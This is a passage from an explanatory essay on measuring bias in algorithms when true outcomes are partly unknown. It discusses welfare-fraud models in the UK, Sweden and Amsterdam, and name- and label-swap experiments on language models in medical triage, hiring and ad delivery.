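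The outcome test would have missed the problem for non-UK nationals. Their hit rate was almost the same as that of UK nationals, and the difference was not statistically significant, so there is no sign that the model flagged them on weaker evidence. But because they received more than twice as many referrals at nearly the same hit rate, they also received more than twice as many mistaken ones.

### DWP's definition of a good outcome

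DWP calls an outcome "good" when a group's referral rate and hit rate are consistent, which in practice means both are higher or both are lower. It reasons that fraud isn't evenly distributed, so some groups will have more referrals and more of those referrals will be correct. By this rule, the results were good for couples, people who reported an illness and the two youngest age groups. DWP decided to retrain the model because the results for nationality and the older age groups were inconsistent.

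The rule makes sense as a warning. For ages 55 to 65, the model made more referrals and a smaller share of them were correct. Gaebler and Goel showed that this combination is evidence of a lower bar. Because the model refers requests that pass a threshold on its own scores, those scores probably overstate older people's risk relative to younger people's.

DWP's rule is much weaker as a reason for reassurance. The model referred couples 0.83 times as often as single claimants, and those referrals were correct only 0.24 times as often. If 30% of referrals of single claimants were correct, only about 7% of referrals of couples were. An outcome test would suggest that the model flags couples on weaker grounds, but under DWP's rule the low share of correct referrals counts in the model's favour because the referral rate is low too. On these ratios, couples received more unfounded referrals per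 request than single claimants if more than about 21% of referrals of single claimants were correct.

Infra-marginality could explain the couples' low hit rate. Perhaps the single claimants above the threshold include many blatant frauds, while the couples above it are nearly all borderline cases. The same threshold for both groups could produce this result only if it were no higher than the couples' hit rate, about 7% in the illustration. DWP's figures aren't enough to tell whether this happened, so the result for couples is inconclusive at best.

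The National Audit Office describes the rule as checking that the model selects each group at a rate consistent with the level of fraud in that group. But a hit rate measures fraud only among the people referred. If a model referred one person from a group, and that person had committed fraud, the group's hit rate would be 100% regardless of how much fraud there was among the rest of the group.

### Staff decisions and missed fraud

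DWP's analysis counts a referral as correct if a caseworker refuses the payment. Hiding the risk score stops caseworkers from simply following it, but a referred claimant still has to find and send further evidence. An honest person who can't produce it may be refused and counted as a correct referral. If this happens more often to people who have recently moved to the country, for example, the measured hit rate for non-UK nationals is too high, and their share of unfounded referrals is even larger than the analysis shows. The errors could also persist, because DWP feeds the results of reviews back into the model.

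DWP also sends caseworkers a control group that includes random samples of low-risk and high-risk requests. The low-risk sample is used partly to monitor missed fraud. Referrals from the model were 2.9 times as likely to be fraudulent as requests in the two samples combined. The 2025 assessment doesn't break the combined sample's results down by age or nationality, which would be the first step towards comparing false negative rates.

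The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much fraud the model misses overall. It referred people aged 66 and over, who made up only 0.1% of the data, at 49 times the rate for people aged 35 to 44. DWP advises caution about the older group. Since no rate can exceed 100%, the model can have referred at most about 2% of requests from people aged 35 to 44. The ratios in the table then imply that it referred fewer than 6% of requests overall.

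DWP says that it combined the two random samples "in equal proportions". This presumably means that it took the same fraction of high-risk and low-risk requests, so that the combined sample resembles requests as a whole. If half of the sample had been high-risk requests, the model could hardly have found fraud at more than twice the sample's rate, but it found fraud at 2.9 times that rate. If the sample does resemble requests as a whole, the model catches a share of fraud that is 2.9 times the share of requests it refers, or at most about one in six cases of fraud. Most of the fraud that caseworkers would recognize is then among people the model rates as low risk, and an audit of referrals can't show whether the model misses more of the fraud in some groups than in others.

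### What DWP told Parliament and the monitoring authority

Parliament's Public Accounts Committee asked DWP in January 2025 to share the results of an earlier fairness analysis. DWP shared them in a private briefing in June, then published the new assessment on 17 July. The *Letter from the Permanent Secretary of the Department for Work and Pensions* (2025), dated the next day, is about the publication.

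A second letter, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (Schofield, 2025), followed a committee hearing in December. In it, Schofield, the ministry's most senior official, told the committee that DWP had no "formal random enquiry programme" to measure what proportion of advance requests are fraudulent. The small control sample evidently doesn't serve that purpose. Schofield also said that the model had led staff to reject about 7,000 requests in three years and had directly saved less than £5 million. That is at most about £700 per rejected request. DWP credits its wider controls with preventing much more fraud.

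*What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) quotes Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, who said that these figures raise questions about whether the tool is proportionate. Amnesty International objected that DWP "may have effectively created algorithmic systems that are untestable for discrimination". Age was the only protected characteristic DWP had tested, because too few of the people the model referred had answered DWP's optional equality questions, a problem that more labels wouldn't solve.

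Trendall also reported that DWP would use an "effectiveness assessment" to explain how it had retrained the model. That assessment is the subject of the *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), which DWP sent in July and the committee published in September.

In August 2026 the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens who live in the UK under the Brexit agreements, closed its own inquiry without further action. IMA's *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) says that IMA accepted, based on classified information from DWP, that "nationality, or similar, is not a risk factor in the model". Leaving nationality out of a model doesn't rule out a disparity. The Dutch student-grant formula didn't use ethnicity either, and DWP's own figures show that the model referred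 non-UK nationals more than twice as often as UK nationals.

The authority also concluded that EU citizens with rights under the agreements were at no increased risk of disadvantage. DWP's assessment gives figures only for all non-UK nationals together. The whole disparity may have fallen on people from elsewhere, but the published evidence can't confirm that.

In October a member of Parliament asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, how many of those referrals were upheld, and what the rates were for each protected characteristic. DWP's reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave none of these figures and said that DWP doesn't use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". The advances model refers requests to a caseworker for review, which DWP apparently doesn't count as an investigation. In November, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To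 Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that DWP was testing another model, which picks existing claims for review.

### Sweden's parental benefit model

Journalists in Sweden obtained the kind of random sample that would answer many of the questions about the British model. The Swedish Social Insurance Agency used machine learning to choose whom to investigate among parents who claimed a benefit for staying home with a sick child. The agency refused to release data, but its supervisory body released a dataset from 2017 covering 5,082 people whom the model had selected and 1,047 whom the agency had selected at random. The dataset recorded whether investigators found a mistake in each application.

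Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine* tested the model against six definitions of fairness. The random cases made it possible to estimate how many people in each group had made no mistake, and therefore to estimate false positive rates:

| Comparison | Relative selection rate | Relative false positive rate | Relative hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | Over 1.5 | Over 1.7 | 0.93 |
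| Foreign background, compared with Swedish background | Nearly 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
| No degree, compared with a degree | 3.3 | Over 3 | 1.19 |
| Income below the median, compared with above | 3.0 | Over 3 | 1.09 |

Women made no more mistakes than men in the random sample. Different base rates therefore can't explain why the model selected women more often.

The other three rows show how misleading hit rates can be. Among people who had made no mistake, those with a foreign background were 2.4 times as likely to be flagged as those with a Swedish background. Yet an outcome test would suggest that the model flagged people with a Swedish background on weaker evidence, because its flags were wrong more often for them. The model would also have passed DWP's test for all three disadvantaged groups, since it selected them more often and its flags were correct more often for them. Lighthouse Reports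 found that these groups were overrepresented among the people flagged even after accounting for how many mistakes they made.

The model would also have passed the fairness test that the agency had designed itself. The first step compares a group's share of the people selected by the model with its share of the random sample. A group fails if its share doubles, halves or changes by more than 30 percentage points. If women were half of all applicants, the model could select almost four times as many women as men without failing. Only groups that fail go on to the second step, which compares their share of the people selected with their share of the correct selections. Like DWP's rule, this step uses only data on people the model has flagged.

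Lighthouse Reports also found that the model was more likely to miss mistakes by men, people with a Swedish background, graduates and higher earners. These estimates depend on very few people. In a random sample that the agency used to estimate fraud, 20.2% of applications contained at least one day paid in error. At that rate, the 1,047 random cases would include only about 210 mistakes to divide between groups. The 977,730 applications would include nearly 200,000 mistakes, so the model would have missed more than 97% of them even if all its flags had been correct. It was therefore only slightly more likely to miss mistakes by these groups than by others.

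The labels don't distinguish honest mistakes from fraud, either. The agency estimated fraud by treating the mistakes in any application with two or more wrongly paid days as deliberate. Under that rule, nearly a quarter of the applications with mistakes counted as fraud, but with a cutoff of four days, just over 6% would have. A model could therefore find mistakes equally well in two groups and still send more people from one group to be investigated for suspected fraud when they had only miscounted their days.

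The agency did not dispute the analysis, but argued that wrongly selecting some groups more often does not disadvantage them, because a human investigator always makes the final decision. DWP likewise calls human review its ultimate safeguard. A careful reviewer can prevent a wrongful refusal, but an honest claimant will already have been investigated.

According to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*, the agency stopped using the model in 2025 while Sweden's data protection authority was inspecting it. The authority then closed the case because the model was no longer in use. The agency said it had stopped so it could assess whether the model complied with the EU's AI rules, and that absence data from employers now gave it another way to check claims. Neither body had ruled on whether the model discriminated.

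### Amsterdam's pilot

Amsterdam tried to correct such problems before it relied on its model. The city trained the model to predict which welfare applications deserved investigation, using past cases that staff had judged. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* notes that staff had labelled more than half of these training cases "investigation worthy", although in ordinary work they flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. The city admitted that the label was open to interpretation.

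For the original model, the results by citizenship were:

| | Not Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of everyone in the group | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people flagged | 33.3% | 39.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people who didn't merit investigation | 43.9% | 25.9% |

An outcome test would use the third row, which indicates that the model flagged Dutch applicants on weaker grounds. The other rows all show worse results for applicants who weren't Dutch. The figures imply that 47% to 60% of applicants merited investigation, so the sample evidently resembles the training cases more than it resembles ordinary applicants.

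The city chose to equalize the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of mistaken investigations evenly. This is the same quantity as unfounded referrals per request in the British case, and it is practical to use because the city had to establish the truth only about flagged applications. Equalizing it can still be unfair to honest people in a group with many true cases. Suppose a model wrongly flags ten of every 100 people in each of two groups. If 90 of every 100 people are honest in the first group and only 50 in the second, an honest person's chance of being flagged is 11% in the first and 20% in the second.

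The city tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The city retrained the model, giving more weight to Western applicants who had merited investigation and non-Western applicants who had not, and less weight to the opposite cases. On the same test, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared.

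The city then used the retrained model on all new applications from June to August 2023, and the bias reversed. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others, and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations than the old process, and those investigations were warranted hardly more often. The city shelved it that November. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold could have reduced the number of investigations, but found the reversal harder to explain.

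We know less about the people Amsterdam's model missed. In the first test, experts reinvestigated only the applications it had flagged. For the rest, the label was an ordinary caseworker's judgement that no investigation was needed. Caseworkers had biases of their own, and under the old process they wrongly investigated women more often than men. If they also trusted one group too readily, the model could have missed the same people, and the city would have recorded those cases as correct.

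## Experiments that change only the stated group

The British, Swedish and Dutch audits all compared different people, so a gap between groups could come from the people as well as from the model. A swap experiment instead submits the same case several times, changing only the stated group or a name that signals it. If the outputs differ systematically, the group signal caused the difference.

Economists developed the method to study employers. In an experiment published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés. Résumés with distinctively white names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names (recounted in Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*). An employer would notice two copies of one résumé, but a researcher can submit the same text to a language model as often as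 needed. McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* that nobody can observe how a clinician would have treated the same patient with a different identity, but researchers can test this in a model. This kind of experiment can't show why the model responded to the change.

### What a changed answer proves

Sometimes the right answer is the same in every version of a case. In a fraud check, for example, changing the claimant's name doesn't change whether the claim is honest. If a model flags the claim under one name and clears it under another, exactly one of those answers is wrong.

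The flip rate is the share of pairs in which the two answers differ. Call it f, and let s be the share of pairs in which both answers are wrong. Each flipped pair contains one error and each pair in s contains two, so

error rate in version A + error rate in version B = f + 2s

The two error rates therefore add up to at least f. They can't differ by more than f, because when the two answers agree, both are right or both are wrong.

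Suppose the invented welfare office submits 1,000 claims to a language model twice, once with a name typical of group A and once with a name typical of group B. The model flags 60 claims only under the group A name and 20 only under the group B name, a flip rate of 8%. Several different truths fit these results:

| Truth about the 80 flipped claims | Errors with A's name | Errors with B's name | Accuracy gap |
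|---|---|---|---|
| All are honest | 60 | 20 | A worse by 4 points |
| All are fraudulent | 20 | 60 | B worse by 4 points |
| Half of the 60 and half of the 20 are fraudulent | 40 | 40 | None |
| The 60 are honest and the 20 are fraudulent | 80 | 0 | A worse by 8 points |

In every row, the model makes at least 80 errors across the two versions. Without labels, the office can't tell which errors occur under which name.

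The flips were also uneven, with the model flagging 40 more claims under group A names than under group B names. Base rates can't explain this gap, because the same claims appear under both sets of names. Equalized odds therefore fails on these claims regardless of which ones are fraudulent. It fails even in the third row, where the model makes 40 errors with each set of names, because the model wrongly flags 20 more honest claims under group A names and misses 20 more fraudulent ones under group B names.

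A swap experiment can't detect errors that both versions share. For example, a model that cleared every claim would have a flip rate of zero but miss all the fraud.

The two limits also hold with more than two possible answers, such as five levels of medical urgency. When two ratings of the same case differ, at least one is wrong, and both may be.

### Emergency patients with different labels

Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* describes an experiment that Mahmud Omar and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. They gave nine language models 1,000 emergency department cases, each in 32 versions with different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. The models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for patients labelled as high-income, and no further testing more often for those labelled as low-income. According to Healthcare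 Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025), the models also recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+.

According to the abstract, as relayed by Healthcare Innovation, the models recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ labels about six to seven times as often as "clinically indicated", based on physicians' judgments. But *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, a 2026 review, says six to seven times more often "than other groups". The physicians' baseline provides a reference for judging accuracy, while a comparison with other groups would show only that the outputs differ.

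The two comparisons can give very different numbers. Suppose physicians think that 10% of cases need an assessment, and a model recommends one for 65% of the cases labelled as gay and 40% of the unlabelled versions. For the cases labelled as gay, the model recommends assessments 6.5 times as often as the physicians would, but only about 1.6 times as often as it does for the unlabelled versions. If the physicians are right, the model is wrong about at least 55% of the labelled cases and at least 30% of the unlabelled ones. Someone who compared only the two groups would miss the high error rates in both.

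Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on GPT-5 with 500 cases in *New Model, Old Risks?*. GPT-5 recommended mental health screening in 100% of cases for several LGBTQIA+ labels, compared with 41% to 73% for comparable groups with the older GPT-4o. If the answer is always yes, it can't depend on the patient's symptoms, and it is wrong whenever screening isn't needed.

The 2026 preprint *Asymmetric sociodemographic disparity in evidence-grounded clinical AI* reports a similar problem in OpenEvidence, a tool that bases its answers on medical literature and that tens of thousands of US doctors use daily. The tool was consistent on triage, tests and treatment, but it recommended mental health screening in 78% to 87% of responses about homeless patients, against 9% for the unlabelled versions. If housing doesn't change the right answer, the two error rates add up to at least 69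 percentage points. The tool could be recommending screening for far too many homeless patients, far too few of the others, or some of each.

### How clinical detail changes the effect

A later experiment on dizziness found effects in the opposite direction. In *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*, Tessler, Omar and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 100 invented cases, each in one version without a label and 33 versions with different labels, and asked every question ten times. The models recommended mental health referrals less often for homeless patients (by 7.7 percentage points) and for Black transgender women (by 12.2 points) than for unlabelled patients. They also recommended brain scans 4 points more often for low-income patients, whereas the models in the *Nature Medicine* experiment recommended fewer advanced tests for that group.

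The medical complaint may be part of the reason. *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* (Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues, 2025) used a similar design with stomach and bowel cases and again found more mental health referrals for homeless patients and for some transgender patients. The two experiments also used different sets of models, which may be another part of the reason. Either way, a hospital can't assume that a result for one complaint applies to another.

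The differences in the dizziness experiment shrank when the cases contained clearer diagnostic information. McCalla and colleagues found a stronger version of the same pattern. They wrote 1,152 descriptions of patients with signs of an eating disorder and submitted them to ten model configurations. Half the descriptions met every criterion for anorexia, and the models diagnosed it almost unanimously whatever the patient's background. The other half were deliberately ambiguous, with phrases such as "lost a noticeable amount of weight" instead of a specific percentage. In these cases, the odds that the models would diagnose depression were about six times as high for Black patients as for white patients with identical symptoms.

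If the models diagnosed depression in 30% of the white versions, for instance, an odds ratio of 6.09 would mean that they diagnosed it in 72% of the Black versions. The diagnosis would then be 2.4 times as common, not six times, because an odds ratio compares odds rather than percentages.

In these experiments, the group label has the most influence on cases where the right answer is least certain. That ambiguity also weakens the argument that one of two different answers must be wrong, because the researchers wrote the descriptions to allow more than one diagnosis, and there is no real patient whose condition could show which is correct. The models still treated identical symptoms differently by race, but we can't convert the flip rate into a minimum number of misdiagnoses.

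### Changing a patient's gender

In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) used real patient records from a Boston emergency department. They created 9,346 pairs of records that differed only in the patient's gender and first name, and asked five models to rate each patient's urgency on the five-level scale that US emergency departments use. The share of pairs in which the two versions received different ratings ranged from 9.9% for GPT-4.1-Nano to 43.8% for Nemotron-3-Super.

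So at least one of Nemotron's ratings was wrong in 43.8% of pairs. That figure includes only some of its errors, because its ratings differed from those of hospital staff about 65% of the time.

Gender did not cause all of these flips. When the researchers removed names, ages and genders, the two versions of each case should have become identical, yet DeepSeek-V3.1's ratings still differed in 11.9% of pairs, compared with 12.0% before. Models can answer identical text differently. But the direction of the flips changed. With gender visible, DeepSeek rated the female version as less urgent 2.15 times as often as it did the male version, and with gender hidden the ratio was 1.00. The imbalance is therefore much better evidence of a gender effect than the flip rate is. It was strongest for chest pain, where DeepSeek rated the female version as less urgent in 91 pairs and the male version in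 10.

Young and Matthews don't treat these figures as a measure of clinical harm, because nobody has established the right rating for the invented version of each patient. The female version's urgency rating may be too low, or the male version's too high.

A comparison that did use labels did not reveal the problem. Among patients to whom DeepSeek gave the same rating, hospital admission rates for men and women differed by at most 1.3 percentage points, possibly because flips in opposite directions mostly cancel out. At a flip rate of 12% and a ratio of 2.15 to 1, DeepSeek rated women as less urgent in about 8% of pairs and men in about 4%, a net shift of 4% of patients.

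Newer models still respond to such labels, but how much depends on the question. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, a 2026 audit, added demographic details to requests to assess dental X-rays. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its urgency rating in 0.1% of comparisons but its diagnosis in 14.1%. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 0.2% and 7.4%. The X-ray was the same within each comparison, so when two diagnoses were incompatible, at least one was wrong.

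### Résumés with different names

Hiring experiments have produced conflicting results even on which group the models favour. Gao and colleagues asked 14 models whether to invite applicants to a phone interview, using 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in the name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, treated the two applicants differently in 1,396 pairs (5.8%). It advanced only the applicant with the white name in 953 of these pairs and only the one with the Black name in 443, a gap of 2.1 percentage points.

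If names don't affect who deserves an interview, the error rates for the two sets of names add up to at least 5.8% and differ by at most 5.8 percentage points. But the 2.1-point gap doesn't show which set had the higher error rate. If everyone in the flipped pairs deserved an interview, the model wrongly denied one in 953 cases with the Black name and 443 with the white name. If nobody did, it wrongly granted one in 953 cases with the white name and 443 with the Black name.

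None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names, and nine favoured Black names. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers changed how they trained models to behave after 2023. That is plausible, but their evidence for the earlier period comes from one model. They also found that GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men, whereas *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-3.5 favoured women when scoring about 361,000 résumés.

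*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested how much the surrounding text matters. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) studied a different kind of model, which ranks résumés by how closely they match a job description.

| Experiment | Task | Result by race | Result by gender |
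|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan | Match résumés to job descriptions | White names favoured in 85.1% of tests | Women's names favoured in 11.1% of tests |
| An and colleagues, GPT-3.5 | Score from 0 to 100 | Black men scored lower than white men | Women favoured |
| Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo | Yes or no | White names favoured by 2.1 points | Men favoured by 1.9 points |
| Gao and colleagues, later models | Yes or no | No clear gap, or Black names favoured by up to 3.0 points | No clear gap, or women favoured by up to 5.8 points |
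| Karvonen and Marks, simple prompts | Mostly yes or no | Little difference | Little difference |
| Karvonen and Marks, realistic prompts | Mostly yes or no | Black candidates favoured, by up to 12 points | Women favoured, usually by less |

These experiments used different models, but the results also depend on the details of the request. Karvonen and Marks told every model not to discriminate, and this worked when the prompts were short and simple. They then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 percentage points. Asking the models to explain their reasoning before answering removed the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Deleting the phrases about diversity from Meta's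 description made little difference.

The models' explanations did not help detect the effect. The researchers examined 63 résumés on which Claude's decision changed with the candidate's stated race or gender, and none of the explanations mentioned either.

The cutoff matters because a name can change a yes-or-no decision only for candidates who score near it. In the experiment by An and colleagues, Black men scored 0.3 points lower on a 100-point scale than comparable white men. But if an employer accepted everyone who scored at least 80, Black men would be 1.4 percentage points less likely to pass. A different cutoff could produce a larger or smaller gap from the same scores.

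That experiment also gave each résumé only one randomly chosen name. Random assignment makes the groups equally qualified on average, so the experiment can measure the net gap between them but not the flip rate. For GPT-3.5-turbo, Gao's team found a flip rate almost three times the net gap.

The choice of names can matter even within a group. When Young and Matthews replaced patients' names with others typical of the same gender and race, such as Keisha with Aaliyah, Gemini-3-Flash changed 18.5% of its urgency ratings. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that models that rank applicants could be as sensitive to changes unrelated to demographics as to changes of race or gender. Researchers who use one name per group could easily mistake this instability for discrimination, so they need many names and should compare swaps between groups with swaps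 within them.

### Job advertisements

A researcher can't show Facebook the same user twice with a different gender. In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021), Basileal Imana, Aleksandra Korolova and John Heidemann instead kept the job's qualifications fixed and changed the employer.

Earlier audits had shown that Facebook delivered advertisements for some jobs mostly to men and others mostly to women. But that skew might reflect who is qualified, if the jobs require different qualifications that men and women hold at different rates. Imana and colleagues ran pairs of advertisements for similar jobs at companies whose existing workers differed by gender. One pair was for delivery drivers at Domino's, where most drivers are men, and at Instacart, where most are women. Men made up a larger share of the Facebook audience for the Domino's advertisement than for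 the Instacart one. They found similar skews for other jobs on Facebook, but not on LinkedIn.

Different qualifications can't explain this result. Facebook may have correctly predicted who would click on each advertisement, since women may have been more interested in working for Instacart. But clicks are only a proxy, and a system that predicts them well can still fail to show a job to equally qualified people.

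The same team later applied the method to college ads. *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024) reported that Meta, Facebook's owner, showed ads for for-profit colleges to relatively more Black users than it did ads for comparable public colleges.

### Objections to holding the case fixed

Critics of résumé experiments object that a name can signal social class as well as race. A model may give a lower score to an applicant with a distinctively Black name because it associates the name with lower family income. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), another résumé experiment, therefore uses its race and gender labels as shorthand for what a name signals, not for anyone's true identity.

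This objection limits what an experiment can show about the cause, but it doesn't affect the minimum number of errors. If the model gives different outputs for two applicants with the same qualifications, it is wrong about at least one of them, whether race or class caused the difference. To separate the effects of race and class, researchers can state race and income explicitly, as in the medical experiments.

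Karvonen and Marks also added a college alumni group to otherwise anonymous résumés. The models favoured applicants linked to the historically Black colleges Howard and Morehouse over those linked to Georgetown and Emory. A college can signal prestige or region as well as race. The researchers had already used a separate set of texts to find patterns in the models' internal activity that corresponded to race. When they neutralized these patterns and the equivalent ones for gender, most of the preference disappeared, which suggests that the models were responding largely to race.

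The problem is more serious when group membership changes the right answer, so Young and Matthews left out 22 cases involving conditions such as pregnancy or prostate disease. Other cases are less clear. Mental illness is more common among homeless people, so a doctor might reasonably screen more of them for it, and some of the difference in OpenEvidence's recommendations could be correct.

We can adjust the limit for yes-or-no answers. Let d be the share of pairs in which the right answer really does differ. The model then makes exactly one error in every pair where it changes its answer and shouldn't, or should and doesn't. As a result,

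error rate in version A + error rate in version B ≥ |f − d|

In *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care*, graders judged that the answers should be the same for 91% of the question pairs. In a yes-or-no test with the same mix, d would be 9%. A model that never changed its answer would have error rates on the two versions that add up to at least 9%, while the total could be as low as 3% for a model with a flip rate of 12%. A flip rate of zero is the ideal only if the group never matters. Researchers can find out whether it does by asking experts to judge each version separately, but that requires collecting labels.

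Swapped cases also don't represent the people a system will be used on. Young and Matthews chose cases evenly across levels of urgency, so 16.8% of their patients were in the most urgent category, compared with 5.9% of the hospital's actual patients. An and colleagues used standardized résumés for entry-level jobs and warn that their results may not extend to senior positions. Even Karvonen and Marks's realistic prompts generally lacked a detailed job description. Researchers can reduce this problem by sampling real cases and using the employer's or hospital's own prompt. Otherwise, a swap experiment can show that a model responds to a group label, but it gives a poor estimate of how often the model will do so in use.

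Changing only the stated group cannot reveal a disadvantage that a system produces through other information, whichever cases are tested. The Dutch student-grant formula produced a disparity without using ethnicity, so changing a student's stated ethnicity would have given a flip rate of zero. A researcher could instead change the distance to the parents' home, but that distance may also affect the right answer, so a changed score would no longer prove that one of the two scores was wrong.

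## Open-ended answers that have no single correct version

Conflicting answers can be used to count errors in a swap experiment on yes-or-no questions, but this doesn't work for longer answers. If a chatbot tells Emma to ask for a raise now and tells James to wait for the annual review, both may have received good advice, so the accuracy gap is undefined.

Parts of a long answer can still be right or wrong. Career advice might misstate a legal notice period, for example, and an auditor could compare how often men and women receive such errors. But checking facts requires labels, so Veldanda (2026) left factual correctness out of *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, an audit of how models explain decisions.

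For everything else, auditors have to choose another standard:

- access: whether the system helps every group or refuses some of them
- quality: whether answers to one group are clearer or more complete
- tone: whether answers to one group are warmer, more polite or more hesitant
- stereotype: whether the differences match a harmful stereotype about the groups

An auditor can count refusals fairly easily. To compare quality, tone or stereotypes, the auditor also needs someone or something to rate the answers, and a reason to think the difference matters, since a reference letter with 20 more words isn't necessarily better.

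### Which image tags go with "man" and "woman"

An image-tagging model attaches words such as "bicycle" or "lipstick" to a photo. Whether a photo shows a bicycle has a right answer, but checking every tag on every photo is rarely practical. Open Images, for example, is a public collection of millions of photos with nearly 20,000 different tags. Other tags, such as "beauty", have no right answer. That tag was automatically applied to 562,445 photos in the collection, and inspecting them could not establish how many are tagged correctly.

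Aka, Burke and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Model Biases in the Absence of Ground Truth*, therefore measured which tags appear together. Their preferred measure starts from pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two tags share a photo with how often they would do so if they were unrelated. Normalized PMI (nPMI) then divides by a term that depends on how rare the combination is:

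PMI(x, y) = ln [P(x and y) / (P(x) × P(y))]

nPMI(x, y) = PMI(x, y) / −ln P(x and y)

The result runs from −1, when two tags never appear together, to 1, when they always do. Unrelated tags score 0. (The paper's appendix omits the minus sign from the formula, which would reverse the direction of every result.) The association gap for a tag is its nPMI with "man" minus its nPMI with "woman".

In an invented collection of 10,000 photos, let the model tag 2,000 photos "man" and 2,000 "woman":

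| | Bicycle | Unicycle |
|---|---|---|
| Photos with this tag | 400 | 20 |
| Also tagged "man" | 160 | 8 |
| Also tagged "woman" | 40 | 2 |
| Expected with each gender tag if unrelated | 80 | 4 |
| Difference in rates | 8% − 2% = 6 points | 0.4% − 0.1% = 0.3 points |
| PMI gap | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| nPMI gap | 0.29 | 0.18 |

"Bicycle" appears with "man" twice as often as chance would predict, so the PMI is ln 2, or 0.69. Both tags appear on 1.6% of all photos, so dividing the PMI by −ln 0.016, or 4.14, gives an nPMI of 0.17. "Bicycle" appears with "woman" half as often as chance would predict, and the same calculation gives an nPMI of −0.13, a gap of about 0.29.

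Both tags are four times as common with "man" as with "woman". The unicycle gap looks negligible when measured by the difference in rates. Measured by PMI, the two gaps are equal, even though removing the tag from one photo of a woman would double the unicycle ratio. In Open Images, the 100 most skewed tags by difference in rates each appeared on at least 6,104 photos, and none of the top 100 by PMI appeared on more than 10,551. Aka and colleagues prefer nPMI because its list included both rare and common tags. The tags most strongly linked to "woman" by nPMI included "long hair", "lipstick" and "photo shoot".

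An association gap is an output disparity. It shows that the model's tags connect bicycles with men more than with women, but not that any tag is wrong. All 200 bicycle tags on these photos could be correct if the photographers took more pictures of men cycling, or the model could have missed 120 bicycles in photos of women. Someone would have to look at the photos to find out.

The gender tags are a further problem because the model predicts them too. If it tags people as women partly because they have long hair, then "long hair" will tend to appear with "woman" even if the model recognizes hair perfectly. Aka and colleagues left a comparison with ground truth for later work. Without one, the method is most useful for ranking thousands of tags so people know which to inspect.

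### ChatGPT's answers to users with different names

ChatGPT can remember a user's name from earlier conversations. In the OpenAI study *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) tested whether the name changes the answers. They had six OpenAI models answer the first messages of 1.1 million real conversations as if the users had different first names. "First-person" refers to fairness towards the user, as opposed to someone the user is assessing, such as a job applicant.

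Another model, GPT-4o, rated the quality of the answers on nine criteria, including accuracy and clarity. To find stereotypes, it read a request with two answers and decided whether giving one to a woman and the other to a man would represent a harmful stereotype, and if so, which answer would go to whom. It wasn't told who had actually received each answer.

One user asked for project ideas for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If the model picks each meaning half the time for everyone, then in 25% of pairs the woman gets education and the man gets engineering, purely by chance. In another 25% it is the other way round. The study's net rate is the first rate minus the second, which is zero here. If women got education 60% of the time and men 50%, the net rate would be 30% minus 20%, or 10%. For a two-way choice like this, the net rate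 equals the difference between the groups' output rates, and the judge adds the opinion that the difference is harmful.

GPT-4o's assessments showed no statistically significant differences in quality by gender or race. The net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% in a random sample of chats. It was higher for open-ended tasks, and exceeded 2% when users asked the oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo, for a story. The other models stayed below 1% on every task. Before the final stage of training, the models had rates roughly 3 to 12 times as high, which suggests that the method can detect larger differences.

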